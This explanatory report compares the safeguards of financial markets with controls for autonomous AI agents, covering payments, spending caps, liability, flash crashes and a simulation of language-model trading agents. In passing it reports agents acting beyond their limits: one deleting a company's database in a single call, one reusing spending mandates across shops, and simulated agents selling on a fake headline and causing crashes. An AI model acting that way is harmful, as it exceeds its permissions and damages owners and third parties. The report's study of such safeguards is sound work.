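CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it new detection settings. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released faulty settings at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that connected after the withdrawal were safe, but many that had already received the settings crashed.

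Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a notice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Most customers could get a safe version automatically by restarting their machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*, but some had to delete the bad file by hand. Microsoft released a repair tool that staff could run from a USB drive. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

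*IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, by Tang, Tierno and Zhu, lists airlines, banks, retailers and emergency service providers among the organisations affected. Repairing their computers did not undo what had happened while they were down, such as an airline passenger missing a holiday.

The faulty update was also closer to a share order than to free-form code. CrowdStrike describes such settings as "fields and values", and a program called the Content Validator checked them before release. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the faulty settings passed because the validator was designed as if Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information to compare with the settings, when it supplied only 20. Earlier settings accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it. The new settings required a particular value there, so Falcon tried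 to read a 21st item that did not exist, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

The automatic check failed because it relied on a wrong description of the system it was protecting. A broker's check could fail in the same way if someone entered the wrong credit limit.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release these settings in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if no problems appear. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected devices and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release limits the size of a failure much as a cap on quantity limits an order, even when nobody can predict what the update will do. With security software, however, the machines that wait go longer without protection against new attacks. Companies whose agents change code on many machines could use the same method.

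### Payments

Whether money can be recovered depends largely on how it was paid. A merchant can cancel a card payment before it completes or refund it later. If the merchant refuses, the cardholder often has up to about 120 days to ask the bank to reverse the charge. Banks have an established procedure for these requests, although they may decide against the cardholder.

Instant bank transfers reach the recipient within seconds and are normally final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or already have spent it. Some countries offer compensation instead. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many people tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers only fraud, so it would not help someone whose agent paid the wrong person by mistake.

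Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar each. Once the network that records them confirms a transfer, the sender cannot reverse it. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, which may stop a thief from spending them but does not automatically return them to the victim.

#### How a signed spending mandate works

Because some payments are final, checks before payment matter more. AP2, the agent payment protocol launched by Google, is designed to address the problem that existing systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. PYMNTS reported at the launch that AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intention, the contents of the basket and the payment. It now has two mandates, for checkout and payment, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, while a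 closed one approves a particular purchase.

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy printer toner for at most $200 by Friday. The agent drafts open mandates with the permitted products, shops and amount. The manager reads and signs them on a screen that AP2's rules forbid any language model to operate. The mandates also contain a public key, which others can use to recognise the agent's signature. The specification recommends that the mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

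A shop then sends the agent a signed list of goods totalling $180. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase, which include a hash of the shop's list so that nobody can change the goods or price unnoticed. The company that provides the payment credential checks the payment against the manager's limits, and the shop does the same for the goods. Both must use ordinary program code for these checks, even if they use AI agents for other work. If the total were $220, the payment check would fail and the agent would receive an error.

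The signed limits turn part of an open-ended request into something like an order, with a product, a maximum amount and an expiry date. This works only for limits that a program can check. "At most $200" is easy to check, but "fits our printer" requires a list of compatible product numbers, and "good value" has no obvious test. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but they must supply the procedure for testing each one.

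The agent might also try to use the same open mandates at three shops at once. Each shop would see a purchase under $200, but the total could approach $600. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting open mandates again unless it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. A faulty agent could break that rule, and the credential provider is better placed than the shops to notice because it must approve every payment.

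A mandate does not make a payment reversible. AP2 works with different payment methods, including those that push money directly to the merchant, so the same signed limits could come before a card charge or a final transfer. The specification also leaves disputes for others to handle. Breeden lists settling disputes and deciding who is liable for mistaken payments among the biggest issues that regulators and industry still face. A manager's signature on a $200 limit is good evidence against whoever let the agent spend $220, but it may make it harder for the manager to complain if the agent buys the wrong toner for $180.

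### Physical services

An agent usually books physical work by email, through a website or with a payment, so the checks in those channels apply first. A program can confirm that an address exists, that a time slot is free and that the price is within a limit. Suppose an agent asks a tree surgeon to fell an oak at 14 Mill Lane on Thursday, but the agent's owner lives at number 41. Every automatic check could pass, because both addresses are real, the price is normal and the firm is available that day.

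Physical work is slower than email and software, which gives people more time to catch a mistake. The owner has until Thursday to notice the error in the confirmation, and can still telephone while the crew is on the road. The crew may also ask at the door before cutting anything down. This is a kind of human approval that nobody had to design for AI agents, but workers can only question what looks odd to them. A hurried crew that has the correct paperwork and finds nobody home may start work without asking.

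Agents could weaken this protection by speeding up the arrangements. If the tree surgeon's own agent accepts the job and sends a crew already in the next street, the owner may have ten minutes instead of three days. A firm could deliberately keep a waiting period for work it cannot reverse, as Railway now does for deletions.

After the oak is felled, the firm can refund the fee, and somebody can pay the neighbour or plant a young tree, but a mature oak takes many decades to grow. Other physical mistakes, such as a parcel delivered to the wrong house, are easier to repair, though this takes time and money. Compensation also requires someone who accepts responsibility and can afford to pay.

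The table sets the usual controls in each channel beside those for a share order.

| Action | Checks beforehand | Ways to stop it midway | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Price, size, credit and duplicates | Cancel the unfilled part or pause trading | The exchange may void the trade, but other people's reactions to its price remain |
| Email | Sender, volume, signs of junk or malicious software | Hold waiting messages or suspend the account | No dependable recall; the sender can only correct the message |
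| Code and stored data | Permissions, automatic tests, human review | Pause a staged release or stop a running program | Restore an earlier version or a separate backup; replace leaked passwords, but not leaked private information |
| Payment | Amount, merchant, credential and any signed limits | Decline it, or cancel a card payment before it completes | Refund or dispute a card charge; instant transfers and stablecoins usually depend on the recipient's cooperation |
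| Physical service | Address, time and price, plus the workers' own judgement | Cancel before work starts or call the workers back | Return or repair some things; pay compensation for the rest |

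## Capital requirements and limits on loss

Compensation is worth little if whoever owes it cannot pay. Financial markets therefore require firms to hold capital and post collateral in advance. These requirements have several layers, and only some can stop a faulty program while it is running.

### Who pays, and in what order

The net capital rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), limits a US broker's debts to 15 times its net capital, or eight times in its first year. A broker can instead choose to hold net capital of at least $250,000 or 2% of roughly what its customers owe it, whichever is greater. Net capital is an estimate of what the firm would have left if it had to sell its investments quickly and pay its debts, so the broker must deduct a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of those investments. FINRA's *Net Capital* mentions a 20% haircut for bitcoin, so $1 million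 of bitcoin would count as $800,000.

A broker whose capital falls below the required minimum must generally stop doing business until it raises more. This gives it a reason to avoid large risks, but the capital calculation is not a check on individual orders before they reach an exchange.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's pre-trade checks to include credit limits on the total exposure of each customer and of the broker itself, so a customer should not be able to avoid the limits by spreading orders over several accounts. The EU's counterpart is the technical standard RTS 6. The UK's copy of the text, *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to base their risk limits partly on their capital and to count every order towards the pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. It also requires the trading system to shut itself off after a set number of repeated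 automatic executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

A limit is much weaker if the trader can override it. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this and passed the other $189 billion to a program that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The bank sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices briefly crashed. The bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could override a pop-up warning, according to the FCA notice quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*.

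The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' checks after that crash. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) separates soft blocks, which warn traders, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller ones.

Margin, the third layer, works before and after a trade. A futures trader who has $1 million and must post 10% can hold contracts worth at most $10 million. If the price moves against the trader, the clearing house demands more money (a margin call). For shares, clearing houses calculate much of the margin after brokers have traded, so it does little to stop a program that goes wrong between two calculations.

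If a trader cannot pay a margin call, the clearing house uses the collateral it already holds, then usually some of its own capital, and then the default fund, to which all its members contribute. Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden used all three in September 2018, when the Norwegian trader Einar Aas lost a large bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. According to the BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), it had based his margin on the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, then allowed a 50% offset because it assumed the two prices would keep moving together. FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports that on 10 September the gap between them widened 17 times more than the average in earlier sessions. The sale of his position left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, of which the clearing house paid €7 million and the other members paid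 €107 million.

A default fund can also pay for a software mistake. *The Goldilocks Problem* (McPartland and Lewis, 2017) describes how the South Korean firm HanMag Securities priced options in December 2013 as if they had zero days left instead of 365. Other firms' programs traded against the wrong prices, and HanMag lost about $39.6 million in under two minutes. It could not pay, and Korean law required the exchange to contribute only after losses reached about $190 million, so the clearing house's other members covered the shortfall. The firms that had profited from the mistake still received their money. McPartland and Lewis argue that sharing losses, though it seems unfair to careful members, gives members a reason to watch each other's risks, which they would mostly lack if the clearing house paid for everything.

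| Layer | What it does beforehand | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's net capital | Discourages large risks | Pays the broker's losses |
| Credit limit on orders | Rejects orders that would exceed it | Nothing |
| Margin | Limits the size of a position, if collected before trading | Covers the trader's losses, up to the amount posted |
| Default fund | Gives members a reason to watch each other | Covers losses that a member cannot pay |

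### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was subject to both the net capital rule and Rule 15c3-5 when its software failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the firm still built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

Knight's order router was a program on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues. In the days before the failure, a technician copied new code to seven of the servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same signal that had once switched that function on. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005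 without testing the function again.

When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to fill customer orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

#### How soon a limit would have acted

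The two sides add up to $6.65 billion. The SEC's order does not say how large the positions were at each minute, but if they grew at an even rate, the calculation is simple:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.46 million a second

$200 million ÷ $2.46 million a second = about 81 seconds

A firm-wide limit of $200 million would have stopped Knight's router after about 80 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $14 million instead of $460 million.

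Partway through, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function as well. The positions may therefore have grown more slowly before then. Even at a quarter of the average rate, though, they would have reached $200 million in less than six minutes.

How the limit counts positions matters more. If Knight had subtracted its short sales from its purchases, the total would have been only $350 million after 45 minutes. If that total had grown at an even rate, Knight would have taken almost 26 minutes to reach a $200 million limit, and by then it would have had $3.8 billion of unwanted positions.

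#### Why the existing controls did not act

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed this limit in under a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders.

Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened, and staff had to watch it. Senior staff saw the positions in the account growing when the market opened. The monitor did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held several kinds of position, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

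Other controls were not designed to detect repeated orders. One check blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening, including these 212. Even if it had applied, a price check cannot show that an order has been sent thousands of times. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the repetition. Under its guidance, ESMA now expects this kind of check, to stop a program caught in a loop from trading more than the original order.

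An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. In its compliance reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

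#### The trades that stood

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. One of the six stocks was Wizzard Software, which rose from $3.50 to $14.76, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak's *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

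Knight wanted more trades cancelled, but the SEC kept to the rules it had introduced after the flash crash, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). This was hard on Knight but fair to the people who had sold it shares and could not have known its orders were a mistake. Some other investors who traded that morning still got worse prices than they otherwise would have, because in 37 stocks Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

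Knight's capital was barely enough to absorb most of the damage. The haircut on ordinary shares is generally 15%, so positions of $6.65 billion could have reduced its net capital by up to about $1 billion before it sold anything at a loss. The firm said the failure had "severely impacted" its capital, according to Popper (2012). Five days after the failure, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that a group of Wall Street firms had invested $400 million to keep it in business. Knight paid for its trades, so the clearing house did not have to call on other members.

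Capital therefore helped determine who paid for the failure, but the size of the loss depended on how long people took to stop the router. A capital requirement strictly limits exposure only if software enforces it on orders.

### When collateral makes a fall worse

Demands for collateral can also spread a loss. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $95 million and the fund's stake is $15 million, or about 16%. Unless it can find more cash, it must sell $20 million of shares, about a fifth of its holdings, to get back to 20%. If many funds do this together, prices fall further and their lenders demand more sales.

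Lenders and clearing houses often raise their requirements when prices become more volatile. If this lender raised its requirement to 25% after the fall, the fund would have to sell $35 million instead. Each lender is sensibly protecting itself, but the sales they force can together push down the value of the collateral they all hold.

In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply, and pension funds that had used borrowed money had to sell bonds to meet demands for collateral, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England broke the cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

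An agent with a prepaid budget does not face margin calls, so it would not normally start such a cycle. But it can still run out of money partway through a task. For example, an agent that books travel might cancel its owner's old flight and then be unable to pay for the new one.

### Budgets and spending caps for agents

A prepaid budget is the simplest counterpart to margin. If a card holds $100 and the issuer refuses charges beyond that, the agent cannot spend more, whatever goes wrong in the model. A signed payment mandate can limit a single purchase in the same way.

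Some budgets work more like Knight's risk monitor. A Google Cloud budget, for example, sends an alert when the bill reaches a chosen level but does not by itself cap spending. Billing data can also arrive late. If an agent rents computers at $10 a minute and its owner sees the costs once a day, the agent can spend $14,400 before the owner sees any of it.

A spending limit that counts only completed payments does not restrict commitments to pay later. An agent with a $100 budget could reserve five hotel rooms at $90 each if the hotels charge only on arrival. Knight's position limits had a similar gap because they did not count orders that had been sent but not yet executed. RTS 6 avoids this gap by counting orders when the firm sends them, and an agent's budget could likewise count the full price of a room at booking.

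A company with many agents also needs a limit on their total spending. If 500 agents can each spend $100 a day, the company has put $50,000 a day at risk. It could lose the full amount if the agents all run on the same model and all pay the same fake invoice.

Published designs for trading agents mostly lack such limits. Wang and Saxena examined the seven designs with public code and found that none enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. Hard loss limits of this kind helped prevent crashes in their simulations.

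### Bonds, insurance and liability

A bond is money that an agent's owner deposits and loses if the agent causes harm. Some cryptocurrency networks already use bonds successfully. On Ethereum, people who help confirm transactions must deposit at least 32 ether, and they lose part of the deposit if they sign two contradictory records. A program can prove this offence from the signatures alone, but it usually can't prove that an agent gave careless advice or booked the wrong repair. An organisation has to investigate and decide those cases, and owners would need to trust it, particularly if it gets to keep the money.

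The size of the bond is also hard to choose. A clearing house can recalculate a trader's margin from the latest prices and ask for more. But an agent that has just copied a confidential file has created a possible loss with no market price, and its owner may not know about it.

Liability insurance can cover larger losses than most owners could deposit. Insurers also have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for risky ones, as they do with buildings. But some are moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest of these, when added to a general liability policy, removes coverage for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for several other kinds of policy.

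Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap in cover for AI losses. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance with its own safety standard for agents.

Insurers' caution makes sense because agents may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130, so it can set prices with some confidence. If all the agents run on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that this model fails everywhere at once, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years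 and owes $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

The law can also make developers pay, though US law on this is unsettled. Under a California law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, for example over a defective design. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

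The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for data used at work. A company whose business database was deleted, as PocketOS's was, could not claim under them and would have to rely on its contracts.

Several companies may share the blame for one failure. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this a "problem of many hands" and warn that it makes accountability hard to trace in large systems of agents. On an exchange, the account that made the trade takes the loss first, and firms can argue later about whose software was at fault. People harmed by an agent's mistake may have to establish who was at fault before they receive any compensation.

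### Harm that falls on someone else

Knight started losing its own money with its first bad trades, without anyone having to sue it. But an agent's owner may lose nothing when the agent harms other people. Suppose a shop gives its customer service agent a $100 budget, and the agent accidentally posts a database of 50,000 customers on a public website. Publishing it costs nothing, so the agent stays within its budget. If warning people and dealing with fraud costs $10 per customer, the damage is $500,000, or 5,000 times the budget. Some of the harm, such as the exposure of someone's medical purchases, has no clear price.

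The shop may not be able to pay for this even if a court orders it to. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it may cause. This leaves victims without full compensation and gives the party less reason to be careful.

Suppose a safeguard costs $3,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $10,000, so the safeguard is worth buying, and a company that could pay the full $1 million would buy it. A company with only $100,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1,000 and it would save money by not buying the safeguard. It also has less reason to buy full insurance, since much of the premium would cover harm it could not have paid for itself.

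Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most already do for drivers. That could work for agents that do fairly standard jobs. It would be harder for general-purpose agents because insurers have little experience of their losses. A high compulsory minimum would also shut out small companies, including careful ones. Making developers liable would bring in firms with far more money, but some harms could exceed even their resources, and developers that release their models openly have little control over how people use them.

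### Limits on rate, access and computing power

Limits that do not involve money can serve some of the same purposes as capital requirements. If the shop's agent needs about 200 customer records a day, the shop could cap it at 500. The agent would need 100 days to copy the whole database, which would give someone a good chance of noticing. The shop could also hide customers' addresses and payment details from the agent, so that a leak would do less damage. Neither limit requires the shop to have money or anyone to put a price on privacy.

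Financial regulators also use similar limits. RTS 6 caps both the number of messages a firm can send and the value of its orders. In the Citigroup case, the program sold slowly enough for the trader to cancel, so the bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had passed its controls.

A cap on the number of actions would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it with a single call. A rate limit also does not compensate victims, so insurance or liability still matters when prevention fails.

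People may also evade a limit by opening more accounts. If each account can send 500 emails a day, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 500,000. Requiring a $100 bond for each account makes this harder, since 1,000 accounts would need $100,000 in capital. Computing power offers some of the same protection because it is scarce and costs money. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making senders do a small calculation for each email. If it took ten seconds, one processor could send at most 8,640 emails a day, however many accounts it used, while sending 40 would take less than seven minutes of computing time. A criminal with 1,000 hijacked computers could still send 8.6 million a day, and the computers' owners would pay for the electricity.

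## Tests of what happens when a safeguard is missing

Separating the effects of the four features requires studying crashes in markets that lack at least one of them. These crashes work as natural experiments, although the markets also differ from exchanges with all four features in size, opening hours and who trades there.

### Treasuries, 15 October 2014

That morning, the price of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes. Traders usually track these bonds by their yield, the annual return to a buyer, which falls when the price rises. The yield on the ten-year bond dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in five. Staff from five US agencies found no news that could explain the swing, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

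The electronic platforms for trading the bonds had no circuit breakers. The futures exchange did, but trading there also continued without a halt. Nobody cancelled or adjusted any trades on the platforms the staff examined. The price therefore came back without a halt or any later correction of trades.

Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Automated trading firms kept their prices close together but offered smaller quantities. Orders waiting in the ten-year bond fell to about a fifth of their average for the year, while trading volume reached six to ten times its usual level.

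This is weaker evidence against halts than it seems, because a market that recovers from a small price swing without a halt might still need one in a large swing. A yield change of 0.16 percentage points moves the price of a ten-year bond by only about 1.4%, whereas E-mini futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes in 2010.

The swing also tests how much good records help. The staff had trades and orders from the main platforms, timed to the millisecond or better and with participants' identities, plus the same data for 16 other days. These let them rule out some explanations, such as one very large trade during the 12 minutes, but after nine months they had found no single cause. The cause may lie in dealers' trades with customers or in the market for interest-rate swaps, which their data left out. There may also have been no single cause for better records to find.

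### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The currency market has no central operator. Dealers, mostly banks, trade with clients and with each other, partly on several competing electronic platforms. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar in under a minute, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. The official account, BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributes the fall to a combination of causes, including the low level of trading at that hour and automatic selling by firms hedging options.

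Sterling's fall began in an orderly way, dropping from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in eight seconds with many firms still trading. Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures, and the main currency platform ran short of orders. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* quotes the official conclusion that these events "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues".

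Some dealers' programs use the futures price to help set their offers for the currency itself. If that price stops updating, each dealer can sensibly withdraw as a precaution. The pause in futures trading gave traders there time to think, but it may also have taken buyers away from the currency market, which nobody could pause.

*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by Bank of England staff (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), tried to measure whether ordinary selling could explain the fall in sterling. It used past trading to estimate that the observed sell orders should have lowered the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. By 00:07:15, sterling had fallen 1.8%, which was within that range. Two seconds later, almost no buy orders were left, and the price had dropped much further than the selling could explain.

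The futures pause could explain the difference, but so could the traders on duty at that hour, who had less experience with sterling and were allowed to take less risk. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation. Their data also came from a platform that normally handles only 5–10% of trading between the two currencies. The claim that the futures pause did harm is plausible but unproven, as is the claim that the five-second pause helped in 2010.

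Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018), in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, studied reports of trades in sterling derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange currency later at a price fixed now. During the 21 minutes they classed as the crash, dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of normal. The cost of buying and then immediately selling rose about sixty-fold. Dealers usually pass on their risks by trading with each other, but these trades fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%.

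Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms partly replaced the dealers. They took part in 98% of the volume, up from 35%, and were net buyers. They had no duty to step in, and they charged for doing so by offering worse prices than dealers normally would.

The lack of an operator mattered more after the event than during it, because data providers disagreed about how far sterling had fallen. Some recorded a low of $1.12 and others $1.06. If a customer had told a broker to sell if the price reached $1.10, the sale would have been correct by some providers' figures but not by others'. An exchange settles such disputes with its own record of prices. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) said that a new code of conduct for currency traders would address how firms should determine the lowest price in such events. It also reported no material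 losses at the institutions that matter most to the financial system.

### Cryptocurrency: complete records, no one to reverse a transfer

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public record kept on thousands of computers with different owners. This record is more complete than any US investigators had for shares in 2010. But it identifies accounts by codes instead of names, and usually nobody can reverse an entry.

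#### The DAO theft of 2016

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Members could withdraw their share, but the program sent the money before reducing the member's balance.

An attacker exploited this order of steps. Suppose an account held 100 ether. The attacker's program requested a withdrawal of all 100, and the fund sent it. As soon as the program received the money, it requested the same withdrawal again. The fund had not yet updated the balance, which still showed 100 ether, so it sent another 100. On 17 June the attacker repeated this to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

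Anyone could watch the theft on the public record, but no operator could halt the fund. The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a linked account for several weeks before anyone could spend it. This delay gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July, 33 days after the theft.

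Some users refused because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the record. They kept running the old software, and their version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. An exchange can void a trade within hours under rules its members have already accepted, whereas Ethereum's users had to negotiate the rule after the theft and split their network in the process.

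#### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell. Bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 to about $105,000 within the day. Many traders had borrowed to enlarge their bets, and exchanges automatically close such positions when the collateral runs low. If the trader has bet on a rise, closing the position means selling while prices are already falling.

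Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders in 24 hours, by a widely reported count. The traders' own losses were smaller, because that figure is the full size of the positions. Each exchange had an operator, but no common rule could halt all the exchanges at once.

Binance, the largest exchange, made things worse by valuing customers' collateral at its own prices. A digital dollar called USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it traded near one dollar elsewhere, so Binance closed some positions that were sound by the prices on other venues. It later paid customers about $283 million in compensation.

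Roughly half of the $19 billion was on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. Anyone could see that one account had made well over $100 million by betting on falling prices shortly before the tariff threat. The owner's name was not in the record, so no one could tell from it whether the trader had inside information or was lucky.

Rewriting a blockchain would have been a poor remedy for the October 2025 losses. The ether stolen from the DAO was in one place and had one wrongful holder, whereas in October the exchanges had mostly followed their published rules and many people had taken the other side of the trades. Bitcoin regained more than half of its fall within three days but did not return to $122,000 that year, so part of the fall may have been a reasonable response to the news.

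### A simulated market of language-model traders

Researchers can rerun a simulated trading day with one safeguard removed, which they cannot do with a real crash. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then put up to 800 simulated agents with those trading habits into an artificial market.

#### How the models traded

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received the same 108 market descriptions three times and had to buy, sell or hold, always starting with 300 shares. The descriptions varied the share, its price change over the last five minutes (from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), and whether the position was new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

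With that headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded; DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if it was already losing money; and Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing.

The researchers also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold after a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. Luna mostly held after a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when it said "the President". The name apparently helped Gemini recognise an old hoax, which would not help it against a new one.

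#### What the agents did to the market

The artificial market trades one share for an hour. The share has a fixed true value of $100. Each second, the price moves according to a simple rule:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact starts at $0.0004 a share and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. Besides the agents, the market contains "value traders", who buy whenever the price is below $100 and sell whenever it is above.

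Each agent owns 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time that a popular trading design needed for one decision, though not all agents decide at the same moment. Wang and Saxena tested them with three shocks: the fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. They ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. Without agents, the price fell by 0.1% after the headline, 2.6% after the smaller sale and 9.2% after the larger one.

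The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever model they followed. The main reason is how fast the agents sell. Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the ten-minute sale, but they sell them within about four minutes, each in a single order.

The agents could also worsen a fall that they had not started. In the five-minute sale, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was only 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference because they ignored prices. An average across models would hide these differences, and the 17.3% figure applies only when all the agents use DeepSeek.

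#### Which safeguards worked

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | Five-minute sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price bands like those for large US shares | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
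| Loss limit that stops an agent trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The price bands did not pause trading in any of the 300 fake-headline runs (100 for each model) because the agents sold gradually enough for the bands to move down with the price. For example, if a price falls evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its average over the last five minutes is $96.80, and a 5% band then allows prices down to $91.96. In the five-minute sale, the bands paused trading about twice per run and removed roughly half of the damage the agents had added.

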